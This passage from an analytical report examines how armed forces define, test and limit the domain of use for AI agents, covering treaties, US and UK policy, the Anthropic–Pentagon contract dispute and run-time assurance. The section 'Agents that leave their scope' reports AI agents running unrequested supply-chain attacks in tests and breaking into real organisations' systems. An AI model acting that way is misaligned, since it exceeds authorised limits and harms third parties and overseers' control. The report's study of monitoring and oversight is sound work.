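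A tester couldn't derive a domain of use from these statements. The statements don't specify which sources the agents may consult, what they may store, how many steps they may take alone, or which conditions should end their use. The Department may have written this down in unreleased documents. The word "select" also needs a definition. If agents scan 10,000 reports and show a commander three options, the commander chooses the target, but the agents have already excluded almost everything else.

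### Agents that leave their scope

In the earlier cases, a system left its domain because conditions changed or because a person used it for something else. An agent can also leave its domain by its own actions, while conditions and its instructions stay the same. In 2026, AI developers and outside testers published evidence of this.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks work through software or suppliers that the victims trust. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters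 for dangerous cyber requests switched off.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. Without a published failure rate or description of the tasks, outsiders can't compare this result with the institute's. The decision does show that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to give up a planned release.

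Some agents have exceeded their scope outside simulations. Richard and colleagues point to failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which agents in cyber evaluations broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated that intrusion and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

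All of these cases come from tests of commercial models, and the ones with published details involve hacking, which consists of getting past barriers. An agent that schedules trucks has less reason to attack anything and may have no tools for it. The institute's figures therefore can't be used as estimates for Agent Network or any other military system. The filters also matter, since a model in service would normally have some. However, Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, doubts that safeguards that fail in benign cases would hold in complex military operations.

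Two points do apply to military use. A written scope only describes what an agent is meant to do, and an agent able to act outside it may do so without being asked. How often agents do this can also change greatly between versions of a model. Astra went outside its scope more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tests, so a force that replaced the model in an approved application could not rely on its earlier test results.

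The earlier worst-case calculation shows how much this would matter. Suppose an agent fails in at most 1 per cent of the runs that stay inside its domain, and nobody has evidence about its failure rate in the others. Its overall failure rate could be as high as 7.2 per cent if it leaves the domain in 6.3 per cent of runs, and as high as 29.9 per cent if it leaves in 29.2 per cent.

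## What do the rules require now, and who decides the uses?

An agent can act outside its scope only if someone has written that scope down. Whether an armed force must do so depends on treaties, alliance promises, internal directives and contracts. Most of these call for a defined use without specifying how to define it.

### Five texts on defined use

In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI. Their principle on reliability closely follows the one the US Department of Defense adopted the year before, but it refers to "use cases" and restores the word "robustness". The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration keeps the American wording, including "effectiveness".

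Directive 3000.09, last publicly revised in January 2023, sets out the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out the UK MoD's rules for military AI in general. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to review new weapons.

| Text | Words on defined use | Legal force | Who checks | After a breach |
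|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Political commitment | Each member, through national or NATO procedures | No stated penalty |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "explicit, well-defined uses" | Not legally binding | Each state checks itself | No stated penalty |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Weapons should "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the commander's intentions | Binding on the Department, which can change it | Testers, lawyers and, for some weapons, senior officials | The Department can withhold approval |
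| UK JSP 936, 2024 | The ODD "should be identified" and include the "context of use" | Binding on Ministry of Defence staff | Risk owners and responsible officers in the Ministry | Staff who can't comply must assess and manage the extra risk |
| Article 36, 1977 | None; it asks whether use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" | Binding on parties to the treaty | Each state reviews its own weapons | The state has broken the treaty, but no inspector reads its reviews |

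Article 36 is the only treaty law in the table, and it doesn't mention a defined use. The texts that do mention one either have no legal force or bind only the staff of a ministry, which can rewrite the text.

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to describing conditions of use. The Pentagon wants evidence that an autonomous weapon will work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or ask its operator for instructions, so it has an exit condition and a fallback. But the directive covers autonomy in weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to a planner may fall outside it. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing a level. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the same analysis that described the Pentagon's move to general-purpose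 models, accepts that this flexibility has a military purpose, because weapons and missions vary. But it raises the concern that the flexibility leaves the standard too abstract for agents.

The British rules use the carmakers' term, operational design domain (ODD), and apply it to office software as well as robots. When the UK MoD buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, its staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed it for and those of military use. They must then test how much performance drops. For a delivery drone, the delta might include jamming, night flights and enemy fire.

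The duty is weaker for digital systems such as planning tools, where staff "should" identify the domain of use. Yet the Ministry warns that mistakes in digital systems may be subtler, because a language model can mislead an operator with a plausible wrong answer. The Ministry exempts common office tools from the rules if their output poses little risk, so it too needs a way to prevent drafts from being used as target lists.

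### What a legal reviewer has to know

A lawyer who reviews a weapon under Article 36 checks whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon outright, as with poison gas. If none does, the lawyer asks whether troops could use it lawfully, for example whether they could aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Almost any weapon can be misused, so reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, which somebody has to tell them.

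Suppose engineers fit the imaginary vehicle finder to a drone that attacks what it finds without human approval. It attacks 99 per cent of the military vehicles it encounters and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the civilian ones. In open country near the front, where 90 of every 100 vehicles are military, about one attack in 900 would hit a civilian vehicle. In a town where only five of every 100 are military, about one attack in six would.

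A lawyer might approve the drone for open country but refuse it for a town, even though the software and its error rates are identical in both places. A lawyer who knows only that the drone is for "land warfare" can't give a useful answer, however good the test report is. The lawyer can also attach conditions, such as a minimum distance from any town, and the domain of use then becomes part of the legal approval.

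The intended use also determines whether there is a review at all. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", which clearly excludes a language model that answers soldiers' questions about leave. If a military staff uses the same model to rank targets, lawyers can argue that it has become part of a means of warfare, but states have not agreed on which uses qualify. As Fudan University points out, a force may buy generative AI without calling it a weapon and still use it in ways that influence attacks.

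Even a system that is clearly a weapon can be hard to review if its parts change. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in the same analysis, notes that a single weapon may contain separate AI components for navigation, combining sensor data and recognising patterns. A legal reviewer who approved the weapon needs to know when someone replaces one of these components.

The UK MoD tells its project teams to get legal advice at the start of an AI project and again at any relevant stage. That advice helps when a use changes during development, but less when staff find a new use for a model after delivery, because there may be no project team left to seek it. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. Governments seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can't usually tell what use the lawyers had in mind.

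### Limits on place, time and targets

Another way to control a weapon is to limit the operation instead of changing the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander can reduce that uncertainty by limiting the area and time in which the weapon may attack.

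For years, governments have discussed such limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. In a later draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group proposed restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

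The value of these limits is easiest to see in numbers. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre in an hour, *A* the area in square kilometres, *t* the time in hours, *f* the chance that the weapon attacks a civilian vehicle it meets, and *K* the greatest number of attacks it may make. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then at most:

min ( *K*, *r* × *A* × *t* × *f* )

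Suppose one civilian vehicle enters every two square kilometres each hour, and a weapon mistakenly attacks 1 per cent of those it encounters. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it encounters 500 civilian vehicles and attacks five on average. If the commander limits it to ten square kilometres and one hour, it encounters five and attacks 0.05 on average.

The calculation is still useful when the weapon has left its tested conditions and nobody knows *f*. In the worst case, *f* is 1 and the weapon attacks every civilian vehicle it meets, which would mean five mistakes in the small operation and 500 in the large one. A cap of two attacks would reduce the worst case to two mistakes in either operation. So limits on the operation give some protection even when test results can't, though they don't limit how many people die in each attack.

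Engineers can enforce most of these limits with simple, separate software. A clock measures the duration, a position sensor measures the place, and a counter records the attacks. The limit on target types is harder to enforce this way because it depends on the weapon recognising the target, which is the function most likely to fail in new conditions. The limit on place can also fail, because jamming can cause a position sensor to give a false reading.

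The limits also have drawbacks. A mobile missile launcher may drive out of a ten-kilometre box before the weapon finds it, and a cap on attacks has the same weakness in ship defence as the circuit breakers described earlier.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a stricter rule on targets that earlier drafts had contained. Under that rule, autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then civilians again. An army may lawfully attack the bus only while it serves a military purpose, but it may look the same before and after.

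This proposal makes testing easier. Testers can use pictures of tanks to check whether the software recognises them, but pictures of buses can't show who will be on board a bus on a given day. The ICRC rightly claims only that the risk is significantly lower for targets such as tanks, because a tank's crew may be surrendering even though the tank looks no different.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Better sensors might weaken the legal argument, which depends on how well sensors can recognise surrender, but they would not address the concern about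 who acquires the weapons.

### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The group of experts finished three years of work in September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus. It agreed on elements of an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. The ICRC had called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and it particularly wanted states to keep the duty to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments".

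The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with this text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). American and Russian officials have argued that existing law is enough. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said participants had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

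The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

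As of December 2026, no new treaty obliges a commander to set limits on target type, place, duration and number of attacks, though a future agreement might include them. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents could block a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could negotiate a treaty there, as a majority did with the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the opponents in the CCW include some of the biggest makers of these weapons.

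The American position is closer to the proposed limits than one would guess from the vote. Directive 3000.09 already requires the Pentagon to keep autonomous attacks within an intended time and area. The disagreement is about whether other governments should have a legal right to hold the Pentagon to this requirement.

### American policy after January 2026

That directive is about to change. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed its priority. According to Fudan University, its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including Agent Network, aim to shorten the time the armed forces need to connect new models, test them in operations and put them into daily use. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days.

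On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced President Joe Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance. Biden's guidance had required agencies to record the intended purpose of a high-impact AI system and test the system in a realistic setting. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days and wanted it to match the civilian government's AI rules as far as appropriate.

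The new policy still includes testing. Trump required AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. The definitions of reliability and robustness bear directly on domains of use. Reliability is performance "under given conditions", while robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".

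That definition of robustness restores the idea that the Pentagon dropped in 2020, and it goes further than the Defense Innovation Board did in 2019, since the Board wanted robustness tested within the domain. But testers can't put a system outside its intended conditions until someone has written those conditions down, and the memorandum doesn't assign anyone to do so. It also doesn't specify the required level of performance. Few officers would call a vehicle finder robust if it recognised 99 per cent of trucks in clear air and 40 per cent in fog, yet it would have maintained some level of performance in fog.

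Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more cautious approach. EPIC, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. On defined use, the critics have a point about the guidance that Trump cancelled, but the duty to develop test methods is real. Its effect depends largely on what officials write in those methods, which were due in early October and which the government may keep partly classified.

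Trump also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Fudan University reports that Senator Joni Ernst had already told a hearing in May that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's writers had foreseen. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating".

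No updated directive seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, since it revised its targeting doctrine in April without an announcement. Meanwhile, its plans for autonomous weapons have progressed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots should start operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists cover its commander, its powers to buy equipment and careers for its staff, but not how the weapons will be approved. The 2023 directive applies until a new version takes effect.

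The ethical principles of 2020 also appear to remain in force. Trump's memorandum doesn't mention them. It cancels the Biden memorandum's "associated guidance", but the principles are older than that memorandum, so the cancellation shouldn't apply to them. Fudan University still counted them as part of the American framework in June 2026. It is harder to judge how much they matter in practice, because the Secretary can withdraw them without asking Congress, and every agency must bring its policies into line with the June memorandum, which stresses removing barriers to rapid deployment.

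### Reusing an approval

A counter-drone directive that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows how the Pentagon now handles defined uses when it wants to move quickly. According to the Department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, one safety review is enough for each combination of "system, configuration and use case". The armed services may hold another only if a material change increases the danger. Legal reviews should generally finish within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need.

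The rule makes sense if the use case is precise. Suppose the Army has approved a gun for shooting down small drones over an isolated desert base. Another desert base with the same gun and the same threat gains little from a second review. But a base beside a busy airport could describe its use in the same words, and someone would then have to recognise the airport as a material change. At the same time, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that commanders must treat delay as a risk and that every refusal needs a signed explanation.

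Ten days may be enough for a legal review if the lawyers start with good test reports for the right conditions. The period starts only when they have the necessary information, so its value depends on what information they can require. The memo also allows interim or time-limited approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk, and these approvals have an end date, which many written domains lack.

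### The dispute over Anthropic's exclusions

The argument over permitted uses of general-purpose models has taken place mainly in contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States from its work for the Pentagon. It had otherwise been a willing supplier. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces had used Claude through the software company Palantir in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

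The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to Fudan University, Anthropic refused to remove its two exclusions, and by 5 March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of its technology in military contracts. Anthropic sued. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and don't settle which uses of a model are safe.

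Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exclusion of autonomous weapons partly by arguing that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for them. He also accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and presented the exclusions as general limits on a product, not as a claim to approve particular operations. The Pentagon answered that a company's policy should not take precedence over a lawful mission.

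Other companies accepted broader terms. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced that eight firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, would supply AI to its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Google's agreement reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose". It also says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but it gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. Google could object if it thought an operation lacked appropriate supervision, but it could not stop the operation. Because the networks are classified, it might never learn how the operation was supervised.

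In February, OpenAI published extracts from its own agreement, which allows its AI to be used for "all lawful purposes" except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department is now rewriting that policy. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. Even so, the exclusion does not cover autonomous weapons for which the 2023 rules require no human control.

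The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's bargaining position into presidential policy. No company may have the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the policy as aimed at AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

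If the government has to approve material changes to a model, it can repeat the tests of the applications built on that model before approving a change. The dispute has obscured this benefit to testers.

### What a tester can do with "any lawful use"

A contract for any lawful use excludes some uses, such as planning an attack on civilians, but it does not specify conditions from which a tester could sample. Lawful uses include summarising truck reports, translating radio messages and ranking targets in a language the model handles poorly. The Pentagon said in May that staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. Even if all of these agents are doing lawful work, a tester could not tell from that which ones do it well.

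The law arguably already requires testing, because attackers must take feasible precautions, and relying on an untested targeting tool might breach that duty. "Lawful" therefore has some content as a standard, but it becomes circular when a force uses it to define the domain of use. To decide whether a use is lawful, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails under the conditions of that use, and testers can measure this only after someone has specified those conditions.

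An attack during the war with Iran shows how much the law leaves to others. On 28 February 2026, an explosion at a school in Minab killed at least 165 people. Experts told the Associated Press that strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard facility might have hit the school, and an American official, speaking anonymously, said the United States had very likely carried out the attack. No independent investigators had been able to reach the site, and Fudan University says no public evidence connects the deaths to an AI system.

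Janina Dill, an expert on international law at Oxford, said that attackers who mistook the school for part of the base would still have had a duty to take all feasible steps to verify the target. The law doesn't specify how old a target record may be or how many sources must agree, but a written domain for targeting software could. It might require a satellite image from the past week and a check against the current no-strike list. Testers could then measure how often the software fails when those conditions hold.

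A supplier's ban leaves the same gap. If Anthropic's two exclusions applied, a staff could still use Claude to rank 1,000 targets a day, with a person given 20 seconds to approve each one, because a weapon that waits for approval isn't fully autonomous. The exclusions rule out two uses and provide no evidence about the rest. A ban can also be too wide, because a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over empty sea might pass demanding tests and still count as fully autonomous.

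Amodei's reliability argument resembles one a tester would make, and it implies that the ban on autonomous weapons could end once the evidence of reliability improves. To make the argument testable, someone would have to specify the weapon, the conditions and the highest acceptable failure rate. The ban on mass surveillance is different, because people could still object to surveillance that a model carried out without error.

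### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of the government's position argue that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A supplier that could withdraw its software during a battle would have a power over the armed forces that no election had given it. Supporters also argue from military need. If the ship's missile defence depended on such a supplier, the crew might not learn that the company had objected until they had only 11 seconds to act.

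The democratic argument is weaker where elected representatives can't find out how AI is being used, because they can't limit uses they don't know about. Fudan University observes that outside researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details of AI on classified networks, and that contracts may forbid companies to disclose them. The argument therefore supports laws and informed oversight better than it supports officials' private decisions.

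Commanders have a different claim to decide the uses, because they answer for an attack under the law of war. They also know the place, the enemy and the risks of waiting, so they are well placed to limit the area and duration of an operation. But they usually don't know what images a model was trained on or how it behaves in fog. In 2003, Patriot crews were responsible for decisions that depended on system limits nobody had explained to them.

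Suppliers know more than buyers about the model's training and its recorded failures. They can refuse to sell a product for a task they think it can't handle, as makers of other dangerous equipment do. But they seldom see the classified data the model will run on, and their commercial interests can lead them to promise too much or to ban a use that might embarrass them. A supplier's warning about reliability is therefore valuable evidence, though the buyer should want to check it.

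Testers can do that checking and report, for example, that a program misses 1 per cent of trucks in daylight and that nobody has tried it in snow. But no test can determine whether 1 per cent is acceptable when a miss can kill people. That judgment belongs to the people accountable for the consequences, and they can make it only for conditions that someone has written down.

Fudan University proposes rules that neither the companies nor the military would control. The rules would be graded by risk and would require a review before use, records during use and an investigation afterwards. They would settle who may object and when, but someone would still have to write the conditions for each use. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did not establish who would do that, because it was about who could refuse a use.

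## What can be done when the domain cannot be fixed in advance?

Even when everyone agrees who should write the conditions for a use, the writer may not know them in advance. A staff preparing for a campaign can't list the bridges an enemy will destroy, but it can decide beforehand what the system may do, what its job is, how quickly its use may expand, and when permission to use it ends. The limit on actions fixes the most in advance, because software can enforce it in situations that nobody described, and the end date fixes the least, because it only determines when people must review the permission.

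### Bounding the effects

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

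*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. If a separate monitor detects that the aircraft is about to break a safety limit, a simple backup controller takes over. In the Simplex design, the monitor switches completely to the backup, whereas the software on the X-62A mixed the backup's commands with the pilot's. Engineers must verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, but they don't have to verify the primary controller to the same standard.

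The designers of Auto GCAS didn't need to foresee every reason an aircraft might dive at the ground. The rule works the same way whether the pilot has fainted or is staring at a target, and it could work for a faulty neural network too.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a truck is *d* metres from a wall, travels at *v* metres per second and can brake at *a* metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if:

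*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A truck travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop. If it is already 50 metres from a wall, no backup can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore enforce a stricter limit than simply not hitting the wall.

Pilots may switch off a system that keeps intervening too early. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so that Auto GCAS would normally take over only after an alert pilot would have acted. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", which Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to the system's acceptance.

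Tests that ended in autumn 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. By the earlier rule for trials without a failure, 1,670 independent trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.2 per cent. But recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft and weather, so a cautious tester might count only the 103 flights, which would raise the limit to about 3 per cent. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020. That is strong evidence that it prevents crashes, but a count of rescues doesn't show how often it failed to prevent one.

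Run-time assurance also suits AI that developers update often, because engineers don't have to verify the backup again each time the primary controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, recommends the Simplex design for this kind of software because testing beforehand can't cover everything an open environment may produce. Engineers may not need a fully verified backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues instead checked controllers' commands during operation. This prevented collisions between F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

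The extra software costs money, needs its own tests and gives attackers another way in. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job. They also warn that it doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller, since a planner that never breaks a rule can still produce useless plans.

Run-time assurance typically fails when a limit is missing or the monitor has poor information. Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a terrain database, and its requirements forbid it from taking over when a supporting subsystem has failed. Jamming might therefore remove the protection. The system also doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft, which cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL developed a version that does, but in 2021 it still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions.

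Even an accurate limit may not hold exactly. When a pilot pulled hard on the X-62A's stick, the measured acceleration exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues explain that their software limited the command, but the aircraft responded in more complicated ways than their model predicted. A wider safety margin could have prevented the overshoot but would have left the pilot less freedom.

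### Which harms can become rules?

Runtime constraints suit harms that separate software can measure, predict and stop in time. Examples are flying too low, leaving a set area, making too many attacks and aiming within 500 metres of a listed hospital.

For a software agent, the last chance to intervene usually comes just before it uses a tool. Richard and colleagues describe languages in which testers can write rules about an agent's actions, such as which kinds need prior authorisation. A checker compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks forbidden ones. "Send no order without an officer's signature" can be written as a rule because a program can check for the signature, but "support the main attack" gives it no exact property to check.

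The main protections in the law of war are also hard to write as rules for software. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions in each attack (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that constraints can guarantee that a system never reaches a forbidden state, but that distinction and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to turn into constraints. Software can enforce "do not attack civilians" only if it can recognise civilians, and it is often doubtful that it can. Proportionality also depends on how much an attack would help the commander's plan, which no sensor can measure.

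A force can replace some of these judgments with a cruder rule about where a weapon may be used. The ICRC (2022) proposed limits such as using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, with people able to deactivate them in time. Someone still has to confirm that there are no civilians in the area and keep checking. For autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, the ICRC (2026) wants a ban rather than limits.

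### Narrowing the role

Where software can't limit the harm directly, a force can let the system make proposals and leave the decision to a person or a checking program. *GURU* (2026) extends the Simplex design to this kind of work. Learned agents handle the complex tasks, a validated program provides a dependable alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. In a supply headquarters, a language model might suggest a route while an ordinary route-finding program calculates another. If the model's route breaks a rule, the staff can still use the program's route.

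The check has to look beyond the next step, because a safe turn may still leave a truck without enough fuel to get home. Many runtime filters for vehicles look for immediate dangers, such as a collision or the edge of the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead tests whether a command leaves the rest of the journey possible, including its checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining budget.

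A checker built on the same language model as the planner may repeat the planner's mistakes. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where identical copies of software share the same faults, so engineers use different designs. For the convoy plan, a short program that adds up distances and fuel is therefore a better checker than a second copy of the planner.

People can check things that such a program can't, but they may stop looking closely. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. A 99 per cent approval rate could therefore be a sign of either. They recommend recording how often people reject proposals, and why.

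A staff could also test its reviewers by mixing known bad proposals in with the real ones and using software to stop any that a reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20. The best estimate of the reviewer's catch rate is 80 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. A more precise estimate would take more trials and more of the reviewer's time.

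### Widening the domain in stages

A force can start with a small domain and expand it as it gathers evidence. At first, an agent might plan journeys alongside the staff while nobody acts on its plans. One unit could then use it under close supervision, and then several units in similar terrain could. Before each stage, the force should decide which results would let it continue and which would make it stop.

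Auto GCAS spread roughly this way. Tests ended in 2010, the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. The F-35 followed in 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

AI models can change faster than a force can gather evidence about them. Suppose an agent plans ten convoys a day and the force wants 300 successful plans before expanding its use, which takes at least 30 days. If the developer replaces the model every two weeks and the count restarts each time, the force never gets beyond 140 plans. Even if all 140 succeed, they support an upper limit of about 2.1 per cent on the failure rate, whereas 300 would support a limit of 1 per cent. The force can delay updates until it reaches 300, test each new version faster on recorded journeys,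 or accept weaker evidence.

Not every change needs a full retest. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical device regulation, where a regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. A force might allow routine map updates but require new tests when the developer changes the language model. It could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, run it and the working copy on the same sample of real tasks, and retest if their answers begin to differ.

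Adding another agent should reopen the approval of the whole group, because several agents that are safe separately may not be safe together.

The main weakness of staged use is that the early stages may be too easy. A force will probably start with a well-trained unit in a quiet area, so even 300 good plans there provide little evidence of how the system would perform in a district under attack. The force has to include jamming, missing reports and night journeys in its exercises, or limit the next stage to conditions it has already seen. Staging also can't help much with a system intended for the first hour of a war.

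### Letting approval expire

Some uncertainty will remain after any practical amount of testing, so Richard and colleagues want expiry conditions and a named owner. The owner should be accountable for the system and have the authority to stop it.

The right expiry date depends on how quickly conditions change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a change makes the old test results invalid, and nobody notices until the next retest. If λ is the daily rate of such changes and *T* the number of days between retests, the average share of time the system runs on invalid evidence is:

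1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

This comes to about 14 per cent of the time for a 30-day approval and about 34 per cent for a 90-day approval. The shorter period requires about 12 retests a year instead of four. The calculation assumes that each retest finds any change and that the developers correct the system at once, so the real percentages could be higher.

An approval can end sooner if a warning signal appears, such as a rise in rejected proposals, a new type of jammer or a difference between the frozen and working copies. Richard and colleagues caution that a monitor with a continually updated baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, because the baseline shifts with it. They recommend also comparing behaviour with a fixed reference. Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a retest or withdrawal, and many of the methods they discuss have not been validated in military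 command.

Time-limited approval fails when staff renew it as a formality. It can also lapse halfway through an operation, so staff need a fallback they have practised. If the agent has memory, they must also decide what happens to its stored conclusions, because restarting an agent that still holds last month's road closures could bring back the old errors.

### An approval record for a convoy planner

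Here is how these measures could work together for an imaginary agent that plans supply convoys.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Propose routes, loads and departure times to one brigade's supply officer |
| Area | Listed roads in one district |
| Data sources | Engineers' road report less than two hours old, fuel and weight tables, depot stock list |
| Tools | Route-finding program and read-only access to the data sources |
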